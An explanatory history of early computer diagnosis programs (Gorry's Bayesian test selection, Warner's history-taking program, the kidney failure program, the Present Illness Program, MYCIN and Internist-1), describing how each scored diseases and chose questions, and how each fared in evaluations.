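With these losses, the program would diagnose chondroblastoma whenever its probability was above about 1%. Gorry writes that one mistake was 1,000 times as bad as the other, but the ratio in his printed matrix is 100. Either figure leads to the same diagnosis. The other six diagnoses did not change, because the findings had ruled out chondroblastoma.

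This diagnosis is a failure if scored simply as a hit or a miss, but it was the right choice on the available evidence by the standard Gorry had set for the program. Which view is more sensible depends on how the diagnosis is used. If it only decides which tumour to check for first, the program's caution does little harm. If the surgeon operates on it, the loss of 1,000 has to reflect the harm from the wrong operation, and it can't because the number was made up.

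A second experiment treated chondrosarcoma as the serious disease. (The printed matrix puts the high losses under chondroblastoma, but the results fit the text, which names chondrosarcoma.) Chondrosarcoma is hard to exclude, and it often remained a possible diagnosis when the patient had something else. The program diagnosed chondrosarcoma in all seven simulated patients, including one for whom it gave osteosarcoma a probability of 0.91.

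It also chose only one to five tests per patient, and often stopped with several diseases still plausible. With losses of this size, the program would diagnose chondrosarcoma unless its probability fell below about 1%. A single test could seldom lower it that far, so each test looked useless on its own. Gorry gave this explanation himself and attributed the problem to the program looking only one test ahead.

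### A shortcut that clung to its first impression

Gorry also measured how much his shortcuts reduced the computing. He first tried evaluating only the tests relevant to the leading diagnosis. The program ran as many tests as before, and the computing fell only slightly.

His second shortcut, which set aside any test that looked no better than stopping, saved much more. It cut the average number of decision nodes the program examined from 350 to 208 for the heart patients and from 243 to 150 for the bone patients.

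The shortcut led to poorer choices of tests. Heart patients underwent an average of 7 chosen tests instead of 5.8. Gorry reports that the average for bone patients fell from 7.1 to 6.6, but the tests he lists add up to 73 without the shortcut and 81 with it. One bone diagnosis also changed from right to wrong. The patient had a giant cell tumour, to which the standard method gave a probability of 0.78 after nine tests. With the shortcut, the program stopped after seven tests and gave chondroblastoma a probability of 0.73.

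Gorry compared the shortcut to a diagnostician who seizes on an early view of the case and is reluctant to give it up. The program kept working through the tests that had looked useful at first, even after new findings had made the discarded ones more valuable. He proposed storing the disease probabilities with each batch of discarded tests, so the program could restore a batch once the probabilities had changed enough.

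The shortcut did correct one mistake. With it, the program used 16 tests instead of 10 on the heart patient who had nothing wrong, and ranked "normal" first. The correction was probably luck, because the full set of 33 tests had given the wrong answer for this patient. It also shows how little one patient's result can reveal about a method of choosing tests.

### Taking a patient's history by computer

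Warner's group later built its own sequential program, which questioned patients directly. *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis* (Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens, 1972) describes its strategy as somewhat similar to that of Gorry and Barnett's program. It covered 134 diseases and 320 questions, and patients used it at a screening clinic while entering a large general hospital.

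Earlier history-taking programs mostly followed a branching script, in which each answer determined the next question. One unusual answer could send the patient down the wrong branch, which might never reach the questions about the real problem. To guard against this, Warner and colleagues had every patient answer 50 key questions, arranged in ten sets of five. Each set covered one part of the body or one function.

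The patient saw several questions at a time on a screen and typed the numbers of those to which the answer was yes. Some answers led to follow-up questions. A patient with chest pain, for example, had to say where it was, what brought it on and what relieved it. When no follow-ups remained, the program updated the disease probabilities and chose five new questions based on the two leading diseases:

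1. For each of the two, it picked the question with the highest ratio between the chance of a yes in that disease and the chance of a yes in the average patient.
2. It picked three more questions to separate the two diseases from each other, again taking those with the largest ratios between the chances of a yes.

A question went straight onto the list if a yes was impossible in one of the two diseases but possible in the other.

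This method needs no table of losses and much less computing than Gorry's, because the program never works out what would follow from each possible answer. But a ratio ignores how often patients will say yes. Suppose that 2% of patients with one disease would say yes to a question, and 0.1% of patients with the other. The ratio is 20, but nearly everyone will say no, which barely changes the odds between the two diseases. The rule would still pick this question over one with rates of 90% and 10%, which is far more useful but has a ratio of only 9.

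The program ended a line of questioning when a disease's probability passed 0.90, and it suggested that disease as a diagnosis. It also stopped when no unused question had a ratio of at least 1.2 between the two leading diseases. In that case, it suggested the leading disease if the two had a combined probability above 0.5, and added the second if its own probability was above 0.2.

In either case, the program reset every disease to the same probability and moved on to the next set of key questions. It could therefore find a heart problem and then an unrelated bladder problem, even though each calculation assumed a single disease. But the reset also meant that a rare disease began each line of questioning with the same probability as a common one.

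The doctor received a printout of suggested diagnoses with reasons. In the published sample, the program suggested acute pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), partly because the patient had a recent fever and chest pain that got worse when he lay down or breathed deeply. It also suggested an enlarged prostate, partly because he had difficulty passing urine. The printout separately listed complaints that neither disease explained, such as hearing loss.

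The average patient finished the history in under ten minutes, and the computing cost less than a dollar per patient if the hospital made full use of the machine. Warner and colleagues reported no results on whether the histories were accurate. They were still comparing the program with a fixed questionnaire and with doctors. They had estimated the probabilities themselves and planned to improve them with the help of ten consultants and the discharge diagnoses of about 30 new patients a day.

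### Cheap questions and dangerous tests in kidney failure

Gorry next turned to acute oliguric renal failure, in which the kidneys suddenly produce too little urine. Here the program had to decide whether a test was worth the risk, which neither Warner's questionnaire nor Gorry's first two trials had required. Gorry published the program in 1973 with the physicians Jerome Kassirer, Alvin Essig and William Schwartz. Szolovits, who later rebuilt it for teaching, considers the condition a good fit for a model that allows only one disease, because when a healthy person's kidneys suddenly fail, there is probably a single cause.

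The program covered 14 causes and split the work into two phases. The first had 27 questions and inexpensive laboratory measurements. The second had three invasive tests and eight treatments. The tests were a kidney biopsy and two types of X-ray that require injected dye, and the treatments ranged from intravenous fluids to surgery.

In the first phase, the program asked whichever question would leave the lowest average entropy. Gorry had objected in 1967 that entropy ignores costs and consequences. His objection matters much less when every question is cheap and harmless, and the alternative was an enormous decision tree.

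In Szolovits's reconstruction, the best first question is what the patient's blood pressure was when urine output fell. If it was moderately raised, the probability of acute tubular necrosis (damage to the kidney's tubules) drops from about 25% to almost zero. The program's next question is about protein in the urine, followed by one about kidney size.

The 1973 article printed a sample dialogue, and Szolovits reproduces its last four questions. By then the program rated an obstruction of the urinary tract as highly likely. The main alternatives were functional acute renal failure (a broad label for kidneys that are working badly) and, it appears, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection).

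| Question | Answer | Obstruction | Functional failure | Pyelonephritis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. How large are the kidneys on a plain X-ray? | Large | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 6. Did the patient lose a lot of fluid beforehand? | No | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 7. How much protein is in the urine? | None | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 8. Was there prolonged low blood pressure beforehand? | No | 0.96 | Not listed | 0.03 |

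The last question shows how this method differs from the one in Gorry's thesis. Before that question, obstruction was about 30 times as probable as either alternative. If all errors were equally bad, only an answer at least 30 times as common in one of the alternatives as in obstruction could have changed the diagnosis. If no answer was that much more common, the 1967 program would have given the question no value. An entropy-based program would still ask it, because it makes the diagnosis a little more certain.

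The program moved to the second phase when the probability of one cause reached 95%, a threshold that Szolovits calls arbitrary. It then built a decision tree for the invasive tests and treatments and chose the option with the highest expected utility.

The utilities came from a kidney specialist. An earlier version of the program obtained them through a series of hypothetical choices between a guaranteed outcome, such as curing the patient with a particular operation, and a lottery that gave one outcome with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*. His choices put tests, treatments and their consequences on a single scale. The disease probabilities were also a specialist's estimates.

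Betaque and Gorry (1971), in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem*, reported that the program made the same decisions as expert clinicians in about 90% of cases. In 1972, Gorry put the figure at over 90%. He had also tried the program with numbers from each of two specialists, and each time it agreed with the specialist who supplied them more closely than the other specialist did.

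That last result shows that the method could capture one person's judgement, including any errors in it, but not that patients would do better. Gorry himself wrote that the evaluations of his work had been strongly biased in the program's favour. They covered few diseases, defined them rigidly, and used tests and treatments of a kind that made a simple search effective.

Gorry also described a patient who had acute glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidney's filters, together with severe high blood pressure, which is unusual in that disease. The program made the correct diagnosis and chose the same treatment for it as the doctors. But the doctors also treated the blood pressure, and the program did not. Gorry could easily have added a rule for this, but he doubted that he could keep adding rules for every such case.

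Szolovits is harsher about the 1973 version, which he thinks did not work very well because its probabilities were poor guesses and its utilities did not correspond to anything real. The program recorded only whether a patient got better, stayed the same or got worse, not by how much. His criticism of the utilities applies to the second phase, which had to weigh a risky test against its benefits. The first phase needed only the probabilities. When Szolovits demonstrated the program to doctors in the 1990s, one doctor said that it thought just the way he did.

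## Why did many researchers give up probabilities in the 1970s?

In 1973, the year the kidney program appeared, Gorry also published *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, a reassessment of such work. He argued that a program useful to doctors would need medical concepts, a language for discussing cases with them and a way to explain its advice. Bayes' rule and a table of losses provided none of these. By March 1974, he was seeking funds to simulate an expert taking the "present illness", the opening conversation in which a doctor finds out what has happened to the patient.

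Szolovits and Pauker write in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* (1993) that people in the field often treated Bayesian probability as the norm but thought it impractical. Even Pathfinder's builders tried other methods before they returned to probability, according to *Toward Normative Systems*.

### The objections

One complaint was that probabilistic programs needed too many numbers. With 14 diseases and 27 yes-or-no questions, roughly the size of the kidney program's first phase, the simple Bayes model needs 378 conditional probabilities, and a model that doesn't assume conditional independence needs about 1.9 billion. Szolovits and the physician Stephen Pauker made this argument in a 1978 paper, *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medical Diagnosis*.

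Researchers at the time could reply by keeping the independence assumption and asking a specialist for the 378 numbers. The Leeds team had found that such estimates did worse than real frequencies. But the programs that replaced probabilistic ones also relied on specialists' numbers, often one or two for each pair of disease and finding. The main advantage for their designers was that these numbers didn't have to match anything in hospital records.

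That reply relies on independence, which Szolovits and Pauker call "clearly wrong" as a general assumption. The kidney program, for example, asked about both heavy fluid loss and low blood pressure, which are related because losing fluid lowers blood pressure. Warner's group had merged findings that always occur together, and Gorry had let users state relationships between findings. Both remedies work only for dependencies someone has noticed and written down.

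Dropping Bayes' rule does not remove this problem. Multiplying the odds of a disease by a factor for each finding is the same as adding the logarithms of those factors, so a program that adds points for each finding can also count one piece of evidence twice. Szolovits and Pauker describe Internist-1's scores as somewhat like log odds. Belief networks, which represent only the dependencies that matter, handled the problem better in the 1980s.

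The simple Bayes model was also poorly suited to patients with several diseases. The probabilities of all the diseases in the model add up to 1, so evidence for one disease counts against the others even if the patient has two of them. Listing every pair as a separate disease is impractical on a large scale, since 500 diseases make 124,750 pairs. Gorry's method of grouping the findings solved only part of the problem.

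The non-probabilistic programs handled the problem in different ways, none of which fully satisfied Szolovits and Pauker. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on infections, recommended treatment for every infection it had strong evidence for, whether the patient had two infections or one ambiguous one. This was reasonable because leaving a serious infection untreated is usually much riskier than treating it. The Present Illness Program, which grew out of Gorry's new project, treated all diseases as competing explanations unless its designers had linked them, and it tended to list several without indicating that two might both be true. Internist-1 set aside the findings that one disease explained and then looked for another. Harry Pople, one of its designers, saw the difficulty as part of a larger one. *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (Pople, 1982) treats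 diagnosis as a task in which the doctor must first work out what the problem is.

Reggia later proposed looking for the smallest set of diseases that could account for all the findings. Usually several sets are equally small, and Szolovits and Pauker suggest likelihood as one way to choose among them, which would again involve probability.

Gorry's complaint about explanation concerned the reasoning behind a program's advice. A program using one-step lookahead could justify a test only by its expected loss, which few doctors could check or dispute. This difficulty was real, but it did not make every probabilistic program's questions seem strange. Warner's history-taking program had printed reasons for its diagnoses, and at least one doctor found the kidney program's reasoning familiar.

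The last objection was that the programs contained no knowledge of causes. Szolovits and Pauker imagine a patient with two diseases, one that raises the level of some ion in the blood and one that lowers it. The patient's level could be almost anything, including normal, but nobody would list a normal level as a sign of either disease. Treatment often deliberately creates the same situation by correcting an abnormality while the disease remains.

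This objection applied equally to the alternatives. According to Szolovits and Pauker, all the programs they compared in 1978 relied on associations between diseases and findings, without representing the mechanisms that connect them. Ramesh Patil's ABEL, a later program for disorders of the blood's acidity and salts, did represent mechanisms, at five levels of detail. It started at the simplest level but tended to drop to the most detailed as soon as it encountered anything unexpected. For much of medicine, nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to build such a model.

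In their 1978 paper, Pauker and Szolovits contrasted categorical reasoning, in which a rule settles the matter (as in a flowchart), with probabilistic reasoning, which weighs evidence. They argued that programs should combine the two rather than give up numbers. They also tried to turn the links in the Present Illness Program into probabilities. Once they had assigned a prior to every disease or condition and a conditional probability to every link, the numbers contradicted one another, and they could not find a consistent solution.

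### How physicians chose questions

To build programs that reasoned more like doctors, researchers needed to know how doctors reason. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka watched physicians diagnose actors who played patients. In an article published the same year, Kassirer and Gorry analysed how clinicians take a history. Both studies found that physicians form a few hypotheses almost at once, from very little information, and then choose questions largely to test them. Researchers call this hypothesis-directed questioning.

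Recordings of doctors reasoning aloud suggest that they keep only a short list of hypotheses in mind at once. According to Sherman's (1981) summary of such work in *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects*, doctors usually considered more than 20 hypotheses over a whole case, but specialists never held more than five or six at a time, and non-specialists never more than nine or ten.

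In a thesis at Michigan State University, Michael Gordon argued that early hypotheses save doctors effort by directing their search for information, and help them store and recall what they have learned. He also listed dangers, including settling on a diagnosis too soon and interpreting new evidence to fit it. Gorry had seen something similar in 1967, when one of the shortcuts in his program made it stick to its initial diagnosis.

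These studies describe how doctors choose questions but do not show that doctors choose the best ones. They also contain little about how a program should score diseases. A program can use Bayes' rule and still choose its questions based on the leading diseases, as Warner's history-taking program did. Sherman counts some Bayesian programs as hypothesis-driven for this reason.

### The Present Illness Program

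Pauker, Gorry, Kassirer, Schwartz and Szolovits built the Present Illness Program at MIT and Tufts and described it in 1976. It covered kidney disease. The program stored each disease as a frame, which is a form with named slots for different kinds of knowledge. Sherman later rebuilt it for birth defects, and his sample frame is for achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism. The frame includes:

- triggers, either of which brings the disease under consideration: a bulging forehead, or disproportionately short stature from birth
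- findings that rule the disease out: normal or tall stature, or upper arms and thighs that are not shortened
- findings that together settle the diagnosis: shortened upper arms and thighs, and a hand shaped like a trident
- a disease to consider instead if the short stature is in proportion: Silver syndrome
- weights for the presence and absence of each finding, between −1 and 1

The slots for ruling a disease in or out are categorical. In a research proposal, Gorry had described clinicians as working this way. They often remember a pattern of signs that virtually excludes a disease, and they compare likelihoods when they know of no such pattern.

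The user began by typing in the patient's complaints. The program activated every disease with a matching trigger and dropped any that the findings ruled out. It could also put related diseases on standby, so that any one of their findings would activate them. It then scored the active diseases and asked about the first unanswered finding on the highest-scoring disease's list. After each answer, it repeated this process.

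The score was the average of two figures. The first was the total weight of the known findings divided by the highest total the disease could reach. The second was the share of the patient's findings that the disease explained. In Sherman's frame, a bulging forehead has a weight of 0.9 and shortened upper limbs a weight of 1.0. Suppose these were the only weights, and a patient had the bulging forehead and one unrelated finding. The first figure would be 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 and the second 0.5, for an average of 0.49. If the next answer confirmed the shortened limbs, the figures would rise to 1.0 and 0.67, and the average to 0.83. The program accepted a diagnosis when the first figure passed 0.8 and the average passed 0.5.

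The program asked about each disease's findings in an order its designers had set beforehand, without calculating what an answer might change. In effect, they replaced Warner's single list for all patients with one list per disease. This takes very little computing, and an expert can use the order to express knowledge that no formula contains. In Sherman's version, each list began with findings that nearly always accompany the disease, so their absence would count heavily against it, and then moved on to findings that would help confirm it.

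The method cannot choose a question for how well it would separate the two leading diseases. The topic of its questions can also change after any answer, because each time a new disease takes the lead, the method switches to that disease's list. Some questions were unnecessary. Sherman found that after a user reported that a patient's swelling did not recur, the program would still ask how often it recurred.

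### MYCIN's questions and certainty factors

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford, represented medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) paraphrase one of them in *NEOMYCIN*: if the infection is bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is an alcoholic aged 17 or older, then there is suggestive evidence that the bacterium *Diplococcus pneumoniae* is a cause.

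The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules whose conclusions were relevant to that goal and checked their conditions in order. If a condition was that the infection was meningitis, it looked for rules that could establish this and checked their conditions in the same way. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, it asked the user. If a condition failed, the program abandoned the rule without asking about the remaining conditions.

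The order of the conditions therefore determined the questions. Because the rule above lists age before alcoholism, MYCIN would not ask whether a four-year-old was an alcoholic. The program did not record the reason for this order, so someone who swapped the two conditions would have produced an absurd question without changing the rule's logic.

Each conclusion had a certainty factor between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, the program combined them as

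x + y(1 − x)

Factors of 0.7 and 0.3 thus gave 0.79. Unlike Bayes' rule, this calculation needs no prior probabilities. As a result, a rule gives the same support to a rare organism as to a common one, unless its author has allowed for the difference. The formula can also count evidence twice.

Szolovits and Pauker call the system "idiosyncratic" and say that problems in use forced a revision. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Even if many supporting rules brought the first total to 0.999, a single opposing rule of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. The revised formula divides that difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.995.

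Certainty factors played little part in choosing MYCIN's questions. The program did not rank its hypotheses and pursue the leading one, or look for the most informative question. Clancey and Letsinger write that its questions "appear to skip back and forth randomly among hypotheses". They attribute this to the rules, which were not sorted by conclusion, so a question about one organism could come between two about another. Experts who worked through the same cases aloud organized their knowledge differently.

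MYCIN also relied on the user to suspect a disease first. A doctor who consulted it about meningitis had already thought of meningitis and ordered a culture of the spinal fluid. The program could search its rules exhaustively because the doctor had narrowed the problem.

Clancey and Letsinger wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach students, so the order of questions mattered more to them than to a doctor who only wanted advice. They accepted that formal evaluations had found a high level of expertise in MYCIN's advice. A program can evidently give good advice even if it asks questions in an odd order, at least in a narrow field where its users do not mind answering them all.

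Their own program, NEOMYCIN, kept a changing list of suspected diseases and used general strategies to choose questions. Under one rule, it looked for two diseases on the list that differed in some respect, such as their course, and asked a question that would separate them. In a sample session, the user reported that a four-year-old had double vision. This suggested meningitis, and the program immediately asked how long the child had had abnormal neurological signs. The answer, 13 days, made chronic meningitis more likely than acute.

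In another session, Clancey and Letsinger show the program working towards a question about leukemia. It first asked whether anything had weakened the patient's defences against infection. A "no" would have made the leukemia question and others like it unnecessary. This saves questions much as a good test does in Gorry's scheme, but the programmers had to foresee it. The two sessions show how the strategies work but do not measure how many questions they save.

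### Comparing two ways of asking

Sherman compared the Present Illness Program and Internist-1 by writing his own versions of both, supplying each with data on the same 50 birth defects, and running them on 35 cases. Birth defects suited both programs because they usually occur one at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how well the programs handle patients with several diseases.

| | Present Illness Program | Internist-1 |
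|---|---|---|
| Average number of hypotheses after the opening findings | 5.4 | 23.4 |
| Of these, clearly unsuitable in one physician's judgement | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| Cases with the correct diagnosis | 30 | 34 |
| Cases with a wrong diagnosis | 2 | 0 |
| Average questions before the correct diagnosis | 9.7 | 15.4 |

The Present Illness Program's triggers kept its list of possible diseases about as short as a specialist's. After the opening findings, the list included the right disease in all cases but one. Findings that ruled diseases out also helped a little, but they were risky because the program could not bring back a disease it had excluded. According to Sherman, one stray finding permanently removed the correct diagnosis.

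The saving in questions is less impressive than it looks. Sherman's averages cover only the 31 cases for which he gives a figure for both programs. They leave out three cases that Internist-1 solved after 31, 58 and 78 questions and that the Present Illness Program did not solve. The two programs also stopped at different points. The Present Illness Program accepted a disease once its score was high enough, even if another disease was close behind, which led to both of its wrong diagnoses, while Internist-1 continued until the leading disease was well ahead.

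Sherman assessed the programs' choice of questions separately from their decisions to stop by counting how many questions each needed before the correct disease ranked first and stayed there. In the 13 cases where at least one program needed any questions, Internist-1 averaged 16.3 and the Present Illness Program 9.2. Internist-1 normally asked several questions before recalculating its scores. When Sherman made it recalculate after every answer, its average fell to 11.9, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from using outdated scores.

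Internist-1 had one kind of question that its rival lacked, meant to raise the score of one of the two leading diseases and lower the other's. Sherman tested the value of these questions by replacing them with other kinds. In the 22 cases where Internist-1 asked any questions, it averaged 29.3 with this strategy, 36.1 with questions meant to rule diseases out, and 42.7 with only questions meant to confirm the leading disease. These figures are for a program that stops only when one disease has a clear lead, which makes separating the top two especially useful.

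Neither program could finish the case of a child with an underdeveloped thyroid gland. Both indicated a possible thyroid deficiency present from birth, but they lacked the laboratory results to tell its possible causes apart. The child's physician had not ordered those tests because the treatment was the same for every cause. Gorry's 1967 program would have given such tests no value if its table of losses assigned no loss to mistaking one cause for another. The two newer programs had no table of losses, and Sherman attributes their failure to their lack of knowledge about treatment.

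## How did Internist-1 rank diseases and choose its questions?

Sherman tested a copy of Internist-1's method on 50 birth defects. The original program covered more than 500 diseases because Jack Myers, the physician who started it, wanted help with all of internal medicine. He had run the department of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that by then nobody could know the entire field. Busy doctors also missed unusual diseases that they knew about but did not think of. Ledley and Lusted had made the same complaint in 1959.

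A colleague introduced Myers to Harry Pople, a computer scientist at the university. Neither knew the other's field, so they began with Myers thinking aloud. He worked through dozens of clinicopathological cases, published accounts in which an autopsy or tissue examination had settled a difficult diagnosis. At each step he explained what the findings meant and why he was considering a particular disease. Pople then wrote a program to imitate him, and some people nicknamed it "Jack in the box".

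Pople's first attempt, which reasoned about causes, failed. It searched a network of bodily processes for a single explanation of all the patient's findings. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, writes that the search's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If the patient had two unrelated diseases, or one finding that no disease explained, the search never settled on an answer. The Pittsburgh group gave up after about a year of trying to supply the knowledge of causes that critics said probabilistic programs lacked.

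Randolph Miller, a second-year medical student who could program, joined in March 1973, just as the other two were abandoning that design, though Myers dates the change to 1972. At Myers's suggestion, the new version linked diseases directly to their findings and left out most of the processes in between.

The three men called it DIALOG, for "diagnostic logic", and first demonstrated it in 1974. According to *DIALOG* (Pople, Myers and Miller, 1975), it already covered about half of the major diseases of internal medicine. Lockheed had a system with the same name, so the men renamed theirs Internist. A society of internists that published a journal called *The Internist* objected, so they changed the name to Internist-1.

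### The disease profiles

The program's medical knowledge consisted mainly of disease profiles, lists of the findings that occur in each disease. A contributor, often a senior medical student, chose a disease and read about it in textbooks and then in 50 to 250 journal articles. This took two to four weeks of full-time work. A finding went into the profile only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. Myers then led a seminar that compared the draft with the profiles of similar diseases to look for gaps.

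Next, Myers tested the profile on a textbook case of the disease and on harder published cases. If the program missed a diagnosis, he looked for something missing from the profile but added it only if the medical literature supported the change. Miller considers this decision important because it kept Myers from adjusting the profiles until the test cases came out right.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) reported in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that, after 15 person-years of work, the program contained over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. They estimated that the profiles covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. The program also stored about 2,600 links between diseases, such as one disease causing another, and about 6,500 relationships between findings.

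### Three ratings

Internist-1 used three kinds of rating. Evoking strength describes how strongly a finding suggests a disease, and frequency describes how often the disease produces the finding. Each pairing of a disease and a finding has its own evoking strength and frequency. Import describes how much a finding demands an explanation, whatever the disease, so each finding has only one import. The program converted the ratings into points:

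| Rating | Evoking strength | Frequency | Import |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finding too common to suggest a disease: +1 | – | – |
| 1 | Disease is a rare cause of the finding: +4 | Rare in the disease: −1 | Usually unimportant: −2 |
| 2 | Disease causes a substantial minority of instances: +10 | In a substantial minority of patients: −4 | Often safe to ignore: −6 |
| 3 | Disease is the most common cause: +20 | In about half of patients: −7 | Of medium importance: −10 |
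| 4 | Disease is the overwhelming cause: +40 | In most patients: −15 | Rarely safe to ignore: −20 |
| 5 | Finding proves the disease: +80 | In essentially all patients: −30 | A diagnosis must explain it: −40 |

The first two ratings can differ greatly for the same finding. Miller and colleagues printed one complete profile, for alcoholic hepatitis (liver inflammation from drinking). It gives fever an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. Most patients with the disease have a fever, but so many other diseases cause fever that it hardly suggests this one.

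The frequencies came from the case reports that contributors had read. The evoking strengths came mostly from Myers and other senior clinicians. Miller and colleagues describe all three ratings as shorthand for judgements, since the literature contained no actual figures for most findings. Evoking strength also partly served as the prior probability in Bayes' rule. A common disease causes a larger share of the cases of most findings than a rare one does, so it tends to have higher evoking strengths.

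### Scoring a disease

The user began by typing in the patient's findings, both those present and those known to be absent. For each finding present, the program looked up every disease that could explain it. Sherman adds that a finding could bring a disease onto the list only if its evoking strength for that disease was above 0. The program then scored each disease on the list in four steps:

1. Add points for each finding that the patient has and the disease explains, according to its evoking strength.
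2. Subtract points for each finding that the disease can produce but the patient lacks, according to its frequency.
3. Subtract points for each finding that the patient has but the disease does not explain, according to its import.
4. If the program has already concluded a diagnosis with a link to this disease, add 20 points times the frequency rating of the link.

Findings that nobody had looked for did not affect the score, but the program kept a list of them for each disease and later chose its questions from these lists.

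The points rise steeply because the designers wanted two findings with an evoking strength of 4 to count as much as one with a 5, and two 3s as much as one 4. Pople says they treated the other two ratings similarly. The printed values follow this pattern at the top of each scale but only roughly at the bottom.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, no appetite, a massively enlarged spleen and spider angiomata, which are small clusters of widened blood vessels in the skin. The upper right part of the abdomen is not tender. The program is considering alcoholic hepatitis and an invented disease X:

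| Finding | Patient | Alcoholic hepatitis | Disease X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | Present | +4 | +10 |
| Loss of appetite | Present | +1 | +1 |
| Spider angiomata | Present | +10 | −6 |
| Massively enlarged spleen | Present | −40 | +20 |
| Tender upper right abdomen | Absent | −15 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **−40** | **25** |

The figures for alcoholic hepatitis come from its printed profile, which does not list an enlarged spleen. Myers gives massive enlargement of the spleen an import of 5, so alcoholic hepatitis loses 40 points. The import of 2 for spider angiomata and all of disease X's other ratings are invented. X's profile does not list a tender abdomen, so X loses no points for the absence of that finding.

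X leads by 65 points, 60 of which come from the spleen finding. An important finding counts twice in such a comparison because it raises the score of the disease that explains it and lowers the score of the disease that does not.

Internist-1's score did not account for how dangerous a disease was. The program had no table of losses like Gorry's, so a mild disease and a deadly one got the same score if their ratings were the same. Import was the closest thing to a measure of seriousness, but it was assigned to each finding and affected the score of every disease that failed to explain that finding.

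### Finding the leader's rivals

The highest-scoring diseases for a patient might include liver diseases, kidney diseases and infections, and the patient could have several of them at once. Asking questions to choose between a liver disease and a kidney disease would make little sense if the patient had both. The program therefore had to work out which diseases were alternatives to the top-ranked one for explaining the same findings.

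The designers first expected to do this with a medical classification that put acute viral hepatitis, for example, under liver infections, and liver infections under liver disease. But each disease could have only one place in it, and infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) belongs in two because it can infect the liver and also swells the lymph nodes. The same disease can also look different from one patient to the next.

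They replaced the classification with a rule that depends on the patient's findings. Two diseases are rivals if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. If each explains a finding that the other cannot, the patient may have both.

Of the two diseases in the example, only X explains the spleen and only alcoholic hepatitis explains the spider angiomata, so they are not rivals. The program would set alcoholic hepatitis aside while it investigated X. A disease that explained only the jaundice and the loss of appetite would be a rival to both, because each of them also explains those two findings. The rule therefore does not sort diseases into fixed groups, and the set of rivals can change when the leader changes.

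Once the program concluded that the patient had X, it would remove the three findings that X explained. Alcoholic hepatitis would no longer lose 40 points for the spleen or gain 5 for the jaundice and poor appetite, so its score would rise from −40 to −5. The program would then compare it only with other explanations for the remaining findings. A negative score did not matter, because the program only compared diseases with one another.

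Links between diseases could then raise a disease's score considerably. The printed profile lists hepatic encephalopathy, in which a failing liver disturbs the brain, as a disease that alcoholic hepatitis can cause, and gives that link a frequency of 2. After concluding that a patient had alcoholic hepatitis, the program would add 40 points to the score for encephalopathy, as many as for a finding with an evoking strength of 4. Myers compares this to the way good clinicians prefer related diagnoses to unrelated ones. He remembered the program making as many as eleven correct diagnoses in one case.

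Diseases that affect the whole body tended to outrank diseases of a single organ in this scheme, because their long profiles could explain so many findings. To correct this, the designers divided some whole-body diseases into parts. Lupus in the kidneys, for instance, had its own profile, competed with other kidney diseases, and was linked to the disease as a whole.

Internist-1 always worked on the problem that contained its highest-scoring disease, whereas Gorry's program could put a more serious group of diseases first.

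### Three ways of asking

After finding the leader's rivals, the program chose a way of asking questions, or mode. The choice depended on how many of these diseases were within 45 points of the leader, counting the leader itself:

| Diseases within 45 points | Mode | What the program asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more | Ruling out | Findings that are frequent in the leading diseases |
| Two to four | Discriminating | Findings that would raise one of the top two diseases and lower the other |
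| Only the leader, with the next rival 46 to 89 points behind | Pursuing | Findings that strongly suggest the leader |

The program concluded the diagnosis without asking any questions if the top-ranked disease had no competitors or scored at least 90 points above its nearest competitor.

The printed profile for alcoholic hepatitis shows why the modes led to different questions. Fever adds 1 point and its absence subtracts 15, so a question about it suits ruling out the disease. Mallory bodies, clumps of protein that a pathologist can see in liver cells, have an evoking strength of 3 and a frequency of 3. Finding them adds 20 points and not finding them subtracts 7, so they are better suited to pursuing the diagnosis, although finding them requires a biopsy.

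According to Sherman, a good question in discriminating mode was about an important finding that strongly suggested one disease and was missing from the other's profile. If the finding had an evoking strength of 3 and an import of 4, a "yes" would add 20 points to the first disease's score and subtract 20 from the second's.

Miller and colleagues published a case that includes a question of this type. The program had to choose between chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis, in which the body destroys the small bile ducts in the liver. It asked about fats in the blood because high cholesterol would favour biliary cirrhosis and low cholesterol would favour hepatitis.

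These rules needed much less calculation than Gorry's one-step lookahead. As the designers describe them, the rules relied on the ratings and did not consider how likely each answer was. In ruling-out mode, this was less of a defect than it sounds, because at least four out of five rivals must be wrong if they truly exclude one another. The program therefore had a fair chance of getting a "no" when it asked about their typical findings, though the chance was lower when the real disease produced the same findings.

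Pople also defended this approach on the grounds that doctors often diagnose by elimination. If a patient must have one of three diseases and the doctor can exclude two, the doctor can diagnose the third without running a dangerous test to confirm it. A program that requires a high score for each diagnosis cannot reason this way, because excluding two diseases adds no new evidence for the third. Internist-1 could, because it used the margin between the leading disease's score and those of its rivals. But elimination works only if the right disease is on the list, and Pople acknowledged that the program had no way to check whether it had put together the right list.

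### Cheap questions first

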